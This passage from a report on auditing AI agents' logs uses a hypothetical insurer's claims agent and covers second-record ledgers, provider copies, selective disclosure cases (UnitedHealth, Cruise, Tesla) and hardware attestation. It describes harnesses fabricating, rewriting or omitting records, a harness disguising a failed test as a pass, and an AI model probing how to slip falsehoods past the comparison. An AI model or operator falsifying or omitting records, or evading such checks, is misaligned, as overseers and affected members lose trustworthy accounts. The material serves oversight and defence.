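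The evidence comes from the logs of the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway, and Zhao presents it in five states.

| Evidence | Finding on the email | Effect on the March claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | None, because a configuration records no emails | Undecidable |
| First email: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant beforehand | Complied | Not yet supported, because every other email needs the same check |
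| Second email: the chat window logged a confirmation and the gateway logged delivery to a press address, but the complete list of grants has none that fits | Violation | Contradicted |
| Third email: the agent's entry names no grant, and the server lost its log for that hour in a storage migration | Undecidable | Gives no support |
| Extra email: the gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log omits it and no grant fits | Undecidable, because someone else may have used the account | Gives no support |

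The second email is enough to refute the claim. The gateway's records show that the email went out, the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it, and a complete list of grants would have included any approval. If those records are correct, the claim is false, and finding a lost log later would not change that. Supporting a claim like this is much harder, because one unrecorded exception would make it false. A regulator could refute the insurer's claim about November with a single well-documented refusal. To support the claim, the insurer would have to account for every refusal above $2,000 and show that none could bypass the gateway.

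An agent, or the team that runs it, can get a more favorable verdict by leaving an email out of the log. Neither the second email nor the extra one had a grant, but the agent recorded the second and omitted the extra. The recorded email contradicts the claim, while the omitted one is merely undecidable. Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each email. If that record had identified the agent, the extra email would have contradicted the claim too. Zhao also treats a lost log as a finding separate from the verdict on the claim, which at least prevents an operator from presenting "undecidable" as a clean result.

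Zhao did not test the method, and how long an auditor would need to apply it to thousands of real emails is unknown.

### Why a careful reader is not enough

Without a second record, an auditor can only read the log closely. Readers often miss careful alterations, as the detection rates in the opening section showed. Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers notice what a harness leaves out.

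The researchers returned to the 28 runs in which the harness had written a false record and its hash chain had still verified, this time asking two AI examiners directly whether each record was faithful. One examiner objected to all 14 records with an invented sentence. But it also objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and to 5 of 13 honest ones, so its objections were weak evidence that anything was missing. The other objected to 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and to 11 of 14 honest ones.

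AI examiners also overrated their evidence. When three of them explained what had gone wrong in a run, they said 87% to 96% of the passages they cited were corroborated. Under a fixed rule based on where each passage came from, the share was 41% to 69%. Many of the passages were only the agent's own account of itself.

### A second writer at both boundaries

Dai and colleagues therefore built a second record, which they call a ledger. They placed its two recorders outside the harness's control, at the boundaries the harness has to cross to do any work. A relay at the boundary with the model records each request and reply. The other recorder, at the boundary with the environment, records every program that starts, its exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) and every file that changes.

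The ledger is append-only and hash-chained, and a public timestamp service dates its latest entry. A small program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so comparing the two directly reveals later edits. The whole mechanism takes about 230 lines of code, excluding the rules for reading each harness's format.

The comparison has to run in both directions. Looking up each ledger entry in the harness's record finds omissions, which are items that passed a boundary but never reached the record. Looking up each item from the record in the ledger finds fabrications and rewrites, which leave text in the record that never passed a boundary. The table shows how this might look at the insurer.

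| Item | Harness's log | Second record | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model asks to refuse claim 88-2041 | Present | Present | Match |
| Model asks to open a member's psychiatric notes | Absent | Present | Omission |
| Model reports that it read the attached invoice | Present | Absent | Fabrication |
| Model's reason for refusing claim 88-2050 | "No prior authorisation" | "Could not open the attachment" | Rewrite |

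A program makes the comparison, so the result does not depend on anyone's judgement. For each format, the program needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines that splits the record into individual replies, tool arguments and tool outputs. It also needs a short list of exemptions, because some harnesses legitimately write text of their own, such as error notices.

The exemptions depend on an item's position in the record, never on its wording. An early draft for the coding harness aider exempted passages that contained certain error messages. Dai and colleagues dropped it because a forger could get a false passage exempted by including one of those messages.

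Giving the ledger to AI examiners instead of a program did not help much. They identified the fault in a run about as often with the ledger as without it, within roughly two percentage points on the main set of runs. Most of what they cited from the ledger was again the agent's own words. A ledger can prove that the agent claimed to have run the tests, but the claim may still be false.

### How often the comparison works

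Comparing the log with a second record exposed every falsehood in the 28 runs that had passed the harness's own seal. This test was easy because the researchers knew what to look for. The later tests were closer to what an auditor faces.

| Test | Altered records found | Clean records flagged as containing false text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records on which the researchers had developed the rules, each compared with its unaltered copy | 98 of 115 | Not a fair measure here |
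| Held-out records, each read alone | 109 of 115 | 37, 4 or 1 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| New runs with another vendor's model, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate in the second row is disputed. The program flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named before reading the records. Most of these false alarms came from a run's last tool output, which the harness records but never sends back to the model. The researchers had exempted this output for one format, and they later extended the exemption to two others. That left four false alarms, and a revised rule for aider reduced them to one. The changes look reasonable, but anyone can reduce false alarms by exempting the ones already found, so neither count gives a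 fair estimate of the rate on new records.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and designed the next test to remove the doubt. They published the rules and exemptions in their repository before running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three harnesses. The comparison found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and flagged none of the 84 clean records for false text. It correctly reported missing items in 15 of those clean records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls that the model made.

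A program that never raised an alarm would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of an unrelated run, and the program flagged all 199.

The researchers' registered scoring script could not properly read the database exported from one of the last two harnesses, so it credited the comparison with finding only 3 of 8 omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the comparison found all 8. Without that correction, the total would be 47 of 56 instead of 52.

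A comparison that raised no false alarms in 140 clean records could still have a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If the insurer's agent handled 2,000 claims a day, with one record per claim, that rate would produce about 40 false alarms a day. The insurer should run the comparison on ordinary claims for a few weeks, without changing the rules, before it treats an alarm as a sign of misconduct.

Bugs will probably cause most true alarms. Of 365 unaltered records from the three main sets of runs, the comparison found 33 with an omission or mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of the 33, and none of the errors was an attempt to deceive. Finding them still helps the insurer, because an accidental gap makes a disputed refusal just as hard to explain as a deliberate one.

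Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and had it make 100 attempts to get a falsehood past the comparison. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine passage from the same record succeeded, because the original check tests only whether a passage occurred, not how often. A stricter version counts each genuine passage only once. After a one-line repair, it stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. At the insurer, the equivalent would be copying one real approval onto other claims. The comparison should therefore match the claim number as well as the text, and accept each approval only for the claims it names.

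The overhead was modest. The relay added about one millisecond to each call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checked. The researchers' stored version took up 2.78 times the storage of those records, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

### What the second record can miss

A harness can also falsify what the model receives. Dai and colleagues built one that changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger also recorded the false result, because the harness sent it across the boundary between itself and the model.

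The recorder at the other boundary revealed the false test results because it had recorded the test program's real exit code. It flagged all 11 runs in which the harness hid a failure and none of the 14 honest runs. The model had still repaired the software in most of the runs, but the fault remained in two. One AI examiner correctly reported both as unrepaired when it had only the harness's record. When it also had the ledger, which shares a source with that record, it reported both as repaired, presumably because the false test result looked better supported when it appeared in both records.

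A harness at the insurer could send the model a false message that a member's policy had lapsed. The model would then refuse the member's claim for an apparently valid reason, and a perfect copy of its traffic would confirm that it had received that message. Only the policy database's own log could show that the policy was still in force. Of the capture points available to it, the insurer should therefore use both the gateway for model calls and the gateway for tool calls.

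Even with both boundaries covered, the comparison can't check text that crosses neither, and for some tool outputs the environment side showed only success or failure. Doctors' approvals at the insurer are an important example of what can cross neither boundary. A click in the reviewing software need not pass through the model or the claims database, so that software has to keep its own record under separate control. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes extending the idea to outside services by having every service that an agent contacts sign a receipt for what it observed.

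Dai and colleagues also assume that the harness cannot bypass the recorders. In the GPT-5.5 runs, they enforced this by blocking all of the harness's network connections except the one to the relay. They also gave each writer its own database role so that the harness could not add entries in the environment recorder's name. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

Such isolation can interfere with the work. In an earlier test, it stopped the harness from downloading a list of model settings. The harness then used a much lower limit on reply length, and seven runs ended after a single call. The researchers had to set the limit by hand and repeat the test. The insurer should expect similar problems when it isolates its own harness, and look for them before the agent handles real claims.

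The evidence comes from fourteen programming tasks of at most seven minutes, all run by one operator. A claims agent works all year with changing software, and each of its insurer's many harness updates could introduce a new kind of legitimate text that the exemptions don't cover. The basic logic should still apply to claims work, but the detection rates may differ.

### The model provider's copy

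Comparing the records still assumes that the operator, the party that runs the recorders, is honest. For example, an insurer that controls both records can leave the same refusal out of each.

The model provider is well placed to check the log independently, because every request and reply passes through its servers. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Each copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and comparing the harness's records with the provider's copies gave the same findings on every run. If the operator had rewritten its ledger, the copies would not have matched.

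This worked partly because the researchers fetched the copies within 24 hours. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned only 192 of 268 copies for one and 234 of 316 for the other. Every returned copy matched the log, but nobody outside could verify the remaining 158 calls.

The copies also depend on the customer's settings. OpenAI's *Get chat completion* states that the company returns a call only if the customer asked it to store the call. OpenAI's *Delete chat completion* describes how the customer can delete a stored call. The insurer may therefore be able to delete the provider's copy of an inconvenient reply, although it cannot rewrite the copy this way.

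Most copies do not last long, even if nobody deliberately deletes them. OpenAI's *Your data* gives 30 days as the normal limit for abuse-monitoring logs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days for customers' inputs and outputs, with exceptions such as legal duties and enforcing its usage policy. The agent refused the knee scan on 12 November, so the provider has probably deleted its copy by the time the member complains in January.

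A second record may never have existed. Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI ignores requests to store a call. One variant requires customers to provide storage they control, so the records kept there can't serve as independent evidence against them. Under Anthropic's older agreements of this kind, the company keeps no prompts or replies once it has answered, according to its *API and data retention*. A health insurer has good reasons to want these terms, because its prompts contain diagnoses, but they also remove the best outside evidence of what the model received and answered.

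An auditor can reduce the conflict by fetching copies every day and keeping only a hash of each. If the insurer later produces its version of the exchange, the auditor can check whether it is the original without having stored anyone's medical details. The provider must still hold the text for a day or so, and the insurer must agree to the arrangement before a dispute begins.

The auditor should also get the copies directly from the provider. If the insurer collected them and passed them on, it could alter them or leave some out. Financial auditors do the same when they ask a bank or a customer to confirm a balance. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, requires the auditor to choose the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the answers.

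Even direct access alone does not show that a log is complete. Dai and colleagues fetched each copy by its identification number, which they already had from their own records. If the insurer had left a call out of both its log and its ledger, the auditor would have no number to ask for. The auditor therefore needs the provider's own list of calls for the period, or at least a bill with a total to compare against the log. Neither would show a claim that the insurer had sent to a second agent running on another company's model.

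## When the deploying company leaves things out

The insurer has five ways to keep awkward events out of the record that outsiders see, and none requires forging an entry. It could send claims to a second agent, leave recording off, log too little detail, let entries expire, or disclose only part of what it holds.

A perfectly sealed log can still be incomplete, so an auditor has to start from evidence outside it. Financial auditors do this routinely. Zhao explains that they test completeness by tracing from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, into the books. An auditor who instead picks log entries and looks for evidence behind them examines only events that the company chose to record.

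| What the insurer does | What an outsider might notice | Records the insurer does not control | What can still escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves recording off for some events | A kind of event that never appears in the log | Members' letters, the bank's list of payments, a hospital's log of who opened its notes | Reads of notes that the insurer stores itself |
| Routes claims to another system | Decisions with no matching entry | Letters and payments; bills and call counts from model providers | Work that changes nothing outside, on a model the insurer runs itself |
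| Logs too little detail | Entries without an amount, a reason or an approver | The letter; the provider's copy of the exchange | Anything that happened only inside the insurer |
| Lets records expire | Missing months, or hashes with no text behind them | Copies that members, courts or police hold | Whatever nobody copied in time |
| Discloses selectively | Totals that fall short of the checkpoint's count | Witnesses' checkpoints; original files in someone else's hands | Records that nobody outside knows to ask for |

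### Events that never reach the log

If the insurer stopped logging refusals, thousands of members would still have their refusal letters, and an outside email gateway might have a list of deliveries. If it stopped logging payments, its bank would still have a record of them. Unlogged reads of medical notes are harder to detect, because opening a file changes nothing an outsider can see. The agent's reads of 4,000 psychiatric notes over one weekend would appear in a hospital's access log only if the notes were in the hospital's own system.

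The model provider's call counts could help with that weekend, depending on how finely the provider breaks them down. Suppose each read and each logged action took one call to the model. The provider would count 304,000 calls in November against 300,000 in the log, and the insurer could plausibly attribute the 1.3% difference to retries and tests. A daily breakdown would show 24,000 calls that weekend against 20,000 in the log, which would be much harder to explain. Providers usually bill by the amount of text rather than by the call, so the auditor should ask for both the amount of text and the number of calls.

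If the insurer sends its difficult claims to another company's model, the payments should appear in its accounts, where a financial auditor can find them. A model that the insurer downloads and runs on its own servers involves no such payments. But members get letters about those claims whichever system made the decision.

The insurer could answer that a person decided the claims missing from the agent's log. The auditor should therefore ask for a log of every claim decision, not just the agent's, with a field for who or what made it. The insurer would then have to explain any refusal letter without an entry, whether a person or the agent refused the claim.

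Thin entries are easier to spot than missing ones, because anyone who sees the format can tell which fields are absent, but they are harder to repair afterwards. The member's letter can supply the amount and the stated reason for the refusal, and the provider's copy, if it still exists, can supply what the model read. Neither can show whether Dr Osei opened the file. A regulator should therefore review the format before the agent starts work.

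### Letting records expire

Letting log entries expire suits a company that would rather not have a record, because nobody has to decide to delete them. If the insurer keeps full entries for 60 days, the entry for the knee scan that the agent refused on 12 November disappears on 11 January. If the member complains on 10 January, the insurer has one day to stop the deletion.

An outsider can ask for the retention schedule and its history. A 60-day limit is more suspicious if the insurer shortened it after complaints began than if it dates from the agent's first day. It also matters whether the insurer suspends deletion when a claim is disputed, and whether the suspension covers similar claims. Some laws set minimum retention periods, but a lawsuit can outlast even a period that seems generous. The safest copy is one that someone else keeps on a schedule the insurer does not set.

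### Disclosing part of the record

An insurer with a complete log can still choose what to export. Suppose the regulator asks for every claim refused in November, and the insurer sends all entries with the status "refused". It leaves out 900 claims that the agent closed as "incomplete" after asking for documents that the members had already sent. Every exported entry is genuine, and the gaps in the numbering don't reveal the omission because any filtered export has gaps. The regulator also needs a count of each kind of entry in the log, and the counts should add up to the number of entries in the witnessed checkpoint. It could then see that 900 entries were marked "incomplete" and ask about them.

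UnitedHealth, a health insurer, has been fighting over disclosure since 2023 in a proposed class action. The suit alleges that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny care that members' policies covered, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The company has said that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. It wanted disclosure to begin with whether the tool had replaced physicians' decisions for the named plaintiffs, but the court refused. That limit would have mattered because records about a few people can't show a pattern across thousands.

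The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs sought seven categories of documents and the insurer refused to provide them. On 9 March 2026, the court granted in full the requests about how the company developed and used nH Predict and about any oversight of its use of AI. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the plaintiffs won at least part of what they wanted in six of the seven categories. To get these documents, they had to know what to request and obtain a court order.

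### Cruise's crash reports

Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors, gave its regulator the original evidence of a crash but left out of its written account that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The software failed to detect that she was underneath, so the vehicle then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

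The regulator was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which requires a report within a day of such a crash and another after ten days. Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the morning after it happened, without mentioning the dragging. They also tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day. Its written report, due the same day, omitted the dragging even though it was supposed to cover events before, during and after the crash.

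Cruise's second report, on 11 October, also omitted it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* states that Cruise first included it in a report on 3 November. Under that order, dated 26 September 2024, Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and had to report regularly on its operations for at least two years. In November 2024 it also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted responsibility for submitting a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement.

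A better log would have made little difference here, because NHTSA had the video a month before it had an accurate report. Someone had to watch the video to the end and compare it with the text, which is feasible for one crash. But a regulator that receives 300,000 entries a month from an insurer, along with a two-page summary, will mostly read the summary. So the duty to be truthful has to cover the summary as well as the log, and the regulator should check a few of the summary's statements against the raw entries every time.

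Cruise also reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four of them, which concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It is hard to tell from this whether Cruise tended to play down its software's role or just wrote careless reports.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla, by contrast, said it did not have the evidence at all. On 25 April 2019, a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

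The car packed its data about the crash into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and uploaded it. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. This was standard practice for Teslas, and it left the company with the only easily accessible copy.

Corporal David Riso, who investigated the death for the Florida Highway Patrol, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what his request should include. Tesla then sent call logs and an owner's manual but no snapshot, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025). Whatever the lawyer intended, an investigator who lets a company word the request will probably receive the records the company had in mind.

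Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla told them, and later the court, that it had never received the complete snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the snapshot from deleted data, and found evidence that the car had sent all of it to Tesla. Electrek reports that they also found the file's name, checksum and location on the server. Those details let the plaintiffs demand that specific file, and access logs from Tesla's cloud storage dated it to 18:16 Pacific time, two minutes after the crash.

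Tesla's motives remained in dispute after the dispute over the file had ended. Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 14 April 2025) recounts Tesla's explanation that it indexed snapshots by two identifiers, searched for both, found neither and concluded that the car had sent nothing. The plaintiffs alleged that somebody at Tesla had tried to delete the file, and a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone probably had. Bloom called the failure negligent but was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld evidence or tried to destroy it. Electrek's headline therefore goes further than the court did. Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy", and argued at trial that it had no reason to hide data showing that the driver had time to react.

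Bloom ordered Tesla to repay the plaintiffs' fees and costs over the missing data. The plaintiffs had asked for a default judgment, which would have decided the case in their favour, but that requires proof of bad faith and of harm to their case. Bloom found no significant harm, partly because the plaintiffs had recovered everything three months before the trial. If plaintiffs recover a missing record themselves, then, the company may owe them little more than their expenses, and if they can't recover it, they will struggle to prove that it existed.

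In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla calls the data dispute irrelevant, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably influenced the verdict. Bloom upheld the award in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, and business groups filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

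Recovering the data depended on a device that the police, rather than Tesla, had kept for five years. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, points to a similar backup, a memory card behind the dashboard that can hold data back to the day of purchase, though in a proprietary format that is hard to extract. But backups like these may not stay accessible. The hacker who found the snapshot for the plaintiffs says Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not recover such data from a crash today.

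The format of records can matter as much as access to them. In a different fatal-crash case, a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for handing over test records late and in a form that was "virtually useless to the plaintiffs", as Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*. The insurer's regulator should specify a format and test a sample export before it needs one.

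### How many receipts an auditor needs

The Tesla plaintiffs were looking for one file that they had good reason to believe existed. An auditor of the insurer usually doesn't suspect a particular omission and wants to know whether anything is missing. To check, the auditor can collect receipts (outside records of single actions, such as refusal letters or lines on a bank statement) and see whether each action appears in the log.

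Suppose 1% of actions are missing. A randomly drawn receipt then has a 99% chance of matching an entry. The chance that 300 such receipts all match is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing action. In general, if a share p is missing and the auditor holds n receipts, the chance is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of actions missing | Missing actions a year | Chance that 300 receipts reveal at least one | Receipts needed for a 95% chance |
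| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 365,000 | Almost certain | 29 |
| 1% | 36,500 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,650 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 365 | 3% | About 30,000 |

The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 receipts are as informative about 3.65 million actions as about 100,000. If all 300 match, the auditor can be fairly confident that less than 1% is missing, but tens of thousands of the 3.65 million actions could still be missing. The result covers only the kinds of action that leave receipts, so checking refusal letters can't reveal unlogged reads of psychiatric notes.

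The calculation also assumes that omissions are unrelated to which receipts the auditor draws, but a company with something to hide will omit selectively. Suppose the agent refuses 4,000 claims above $2,000 in a year, and the insurer leaves out the 200 that no doctor reviewed. Those 200 are only 0.0055% of all actions, so 300 random receipts would have a 1.6% chance of including one, and the auditor would need about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Because they are 5% of the large refusals, an auditor who draws only from that group needs about 60 receipts for the same chance. It therefore helps to consider what the insurer would most want to hide before drawing the sample.

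Sampling from large refusals requires a list of them, and that list can't come from the insurer, which would leave out the same 200. Hospitals know which of their invoices the insurer did not pay, and employers that buy cover can ask their staff. These sources also have some bias. Three hundred letters from one hospital provide little evidence about the others, and complaints are useful for finding violations but not for estimating how common they are.

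The calculation is worthless if the insurer knows which receipts the auditor holds, because it can log those 300 actions, omit anything else, and pass every time. Secrecy alone is not enough, since the auditor eventually has to ask about particular claims, and the insurer could then add the missing entries. The insurer should therefore lodge a checkpoint with outside witnesses before the auditor draws the sample. Any entry added afterwards will not be in that checkpoint.

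### Signed receipts for the people affected

An ordinary letter is weak evidence if the insurer disputes it, because a member could have forged it. A signed receipt is much stronger. When the agent refuses the knee scan, the insurer's system would sign a short statement with the claim number, the decision, the time and the hash of the log entry, and print it on the letter as a code. If the entry is later missing or different, the insurer's log contradicts a statement the insurer signed. The receipt can be issued right away, while an inclusion proof, which the letter could also carry, has to wait for the next checkpoint.

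Issuing receipts adds little work, since signing takes very little computing and the refusal letters go out anyway. Checking them is harder, because somebody has to run a service for it and hardly any member will verify a signature unprompted. A regulator or a patients' organisation could offer a web page where members scan the code.

The insurer should not run that page, because it would learn which members keep their receipts. It would also learn this if the checker asked it about one claim at a time. It is better for the checker to hold the hashes of all the entries (about 117 megabytes for a year) and do the comparison itself. Each entry should include a random number before hashing, or the checker could work out short entries by guessing.

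The insurer could also not issue a receipt. A member waiting for an answer will notice a missing letter but may not notice a missing code. A regulator could give members a reason to check by ruling that the time limit for an appeal starts only when the insurer issues a valid receipt. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened. This rule would place it on the insurer, which seems fair because only the insurer could have avoided it.

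### The company's reasons for keeping less

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep and disclose less than an auditor would like. For text, storage cost is usually the weakest of these reasons. If each of the insurer's actions involves 50 kilobytes, a year's log takes up about 183 gigabytes, which costs about $4 a month to store at a typical cloud price of roughly 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Video from a fleet of cars takes up far more space, so it is sensible to delete a car's copy after a successful upload.

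Finding and reviewing records costs far more than storing them. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that UnitedHealth asked for 30 more days to produce tens of thousands of documents, citing the complexity of records spanning nearly a decade, and the judge agreed. An insurer that designs its log for export from the start can avoid part of that work.

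Privacy is a stronger reason. Laws in many places require companies to limit the personal data they keep, and a ten-year archive of diagnoses would do serious harm if it leaked. Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed the policy, with limits on access and retention. The insurer can therefore log that the agent opened a psychiatric file, under whose authority and for which claim, without copying the contents. Even that entry is sensitive, so few people should be able to read it. But privacy doesn't justify leaving the event out, since the log is how a member could learn that someone had opened the file.

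Trade secrets can justify restricting who sees a record. If the insurer published rule 14, clinics could split their invoices to stay below $2,000. A court or regulator can have an independent expert examine the rules in confidence, and the hash in each log entry lets the expert confirm that these were the rules in force at the time.

Honest failure is the hardest explanation for missing entries to assess, because a bug and a cover-up can leave the same gap. The pattern of missing entries can help tell them apart. If refusals make up 10% of all actions and a fault loses entries at random, the chance that five missing entries are all refusals is 1 in 100,000. But an innocent fault can also be selective, for instance if the program that writes refusal letters crashes before it logs them, so the insurer should get a chance to reproduce the fault. An insurer is also much easier to believe if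 it finds a gap in November and records it in the next checkpoint than if it discovers the gap in January, after the member has complained.

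## Proving which software wrote the log

Even if the regulator finds nothing wrong in the source code of the insurer's recorder, the insurer could run another version that drops every refusal no doctor reviewed, and the log would look the same. Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software is running on it, makes such a switch much harder.

Attestation relies on a protected area of the processor and its memory that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says the aim is for users to have to trust only the hardware and the software inside that area. They then need not trust the machine's operating system or its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), both of which the insurer's administrators control.

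### From the chip to the log entry

The insurer's recorder could use attestation as follows:

1. The insurer publishes the recorder's source code and the finished build. Anyone can hash the build to get its measurement, say 4d1f.
2. The processor loads the recorder into protected memory and hashes what it has loaded.
3. The recorder creates a new pair of signing keys. The private key never leaves protected memory.
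4. The recorder requests a report from the processor and supplies its public key and a random number chosen by the regulator. The report includes both, along with the measurement.
5. The chip signs the report with a key that only a genuine chip can have.
6. The regulator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, the measurement against 4d1f, and the random number against the one it sent.
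7. From then on, the recorder signs every log entry with its private key.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains how AMD's server chips measure software and sign the measurements. AMD fuses a unique secret into each chip. The chip combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware (its built-in software) to derive the signing key, so the signature also shows how recent the firmware is.

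The insurer never holds the recorder's private key. A hardware security module would also keep the key from administrators, but it signs whatever the log machine submits, while in the recorder the published code decides what to sign. If the recorder keeps the key only in memory, a restart destroys it, and the new key needs a new report. The log should store every report, so that a court in 2036 can tell which build signed entry 7,412.

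### What a valid report leaves open

A valid signature on entry 7,412 shows that this recorder, unmodified, signed it. If the harness runs outside the protected area and sends a false record of Dr Osei's approval, the recorder will sign that too. The insurer could move the harness inside, but the regulator would then have much more code to inspect, and would have to inspect it again after every update.

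Some checks also need a trustworthy record from outside. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a system in which anyone with the attested record can check that the approved model, scoring rules and prompt were loaded and that the output has not changed since. Another check compares the application that the model evaluated with the original file in the agency's submission system. This check is reliable unless the suspect is the agency, which holds the original file. The regulator should therefore compare the invoice in the insurer's log with the clinic's copy.

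Attestation also does not show that all traffic passed through the recorder. The insurer could run a second harness that bypasses the recorder, and every report from the recorder would still be valid.

The insurer could also remove entries by restarting the recorder with an old copy of the log. The log has to be stored on ordinary disks, which the insurer controls. Suppose the agent makes an embarrassing payment at 14:20. At 14:30 the insurer restarts the recorder and gives it a copy of the log from 14:00. All the seals on that copy are valid, so the recorder continues from there, and half an hour of entries is lost. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes such rollbacks in its threat model. In its design each session starts with no stored data, which wouldn't work for a log because a log has to continue from where it stopped.

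A counter that only goes up, and that the insurer cannot reset, would expose the rollback. The recorder raises the counter with every entry. After the restart, it finds that the log ends at entry 7,390 while the counter is at 7,590, so it stops. An accidental crash can also leave a small gap between the log and the counter, so the recorder needs a way to resume that also records the gap.

A protected clock helps less. Meta describes one that the protected machine sets from an authenticated time service when it starts, and that the hypervisor cannot influence. This would prevent the insurer from backdating replacement entries to 14:20, but the insurer could still drop the originals.

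Outside checkpoints work even without a special counter. When the recorder starts, it can request the latest checkpoint from the witnesses and refuse to extend any log that does not include it. The request should contain a new random number so that the insurer cannot answer with an old reply. The insurer could still discard entries made since the last checkpoint, so the regulator should ask questions about any unexplained restart.

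### Phones that refuse unlisted servers

Attestation achieves little unless someone checks the reports and acts on them. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, the user's device does this automatically. Apple publishes the measurement of every build in a public append-only log. Before sending a request, the device checks the servers' attested measurements against that log and encrypts the request only to the keys of servers that match, so a server running any other software cannot decrypt it.

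Apple supports this check with several other measures. The Secure Enclave, an isolated security component, prevents anyone from copying or extracting the servers' decryption keys. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they have no remote shell, which administrators would normally use to log in and make changes. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre.

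Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if an update becomes available. A phone may therefore rely on a build for up to three months before outsiders can inspect it. If a recorder worked this way and the insurer had listed a new build on 12 November, the day of the knee-scan refusal, outsiders might not have been able to read the code until 10 February. An insurer has less need than Apple for such a delay, and the regulator should ask for the code before the build goes live.

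Apple uses attestation to support a promise to keep no record of a user's data. Its servers delete the data after answering, and the only logs and metrics that can leave the servers are those specified in advance and audited. The insurer has to show that its software does keep records, but an inspector can look for either behaviour in the published code.

The insurer could also have the model provider refuse calls from the claims agent unless they came through an attested recorder. The insurer's own harness could not enforce this, because the insurer can change the harness. Members could submit claims through an app that encrypts them to the recorder's key, so that the insurer could not read a claim before the recorder had logged it. Neither arrangement covers a claim that arrives on paper and goes to a different model. Someone other than the insurer should write the app. Apple's users have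 to trust Apple on this point, because Apple writes the phone software that performs the check.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there depends on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer and update its security guide later in the year.

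### What auditors found in similar systems

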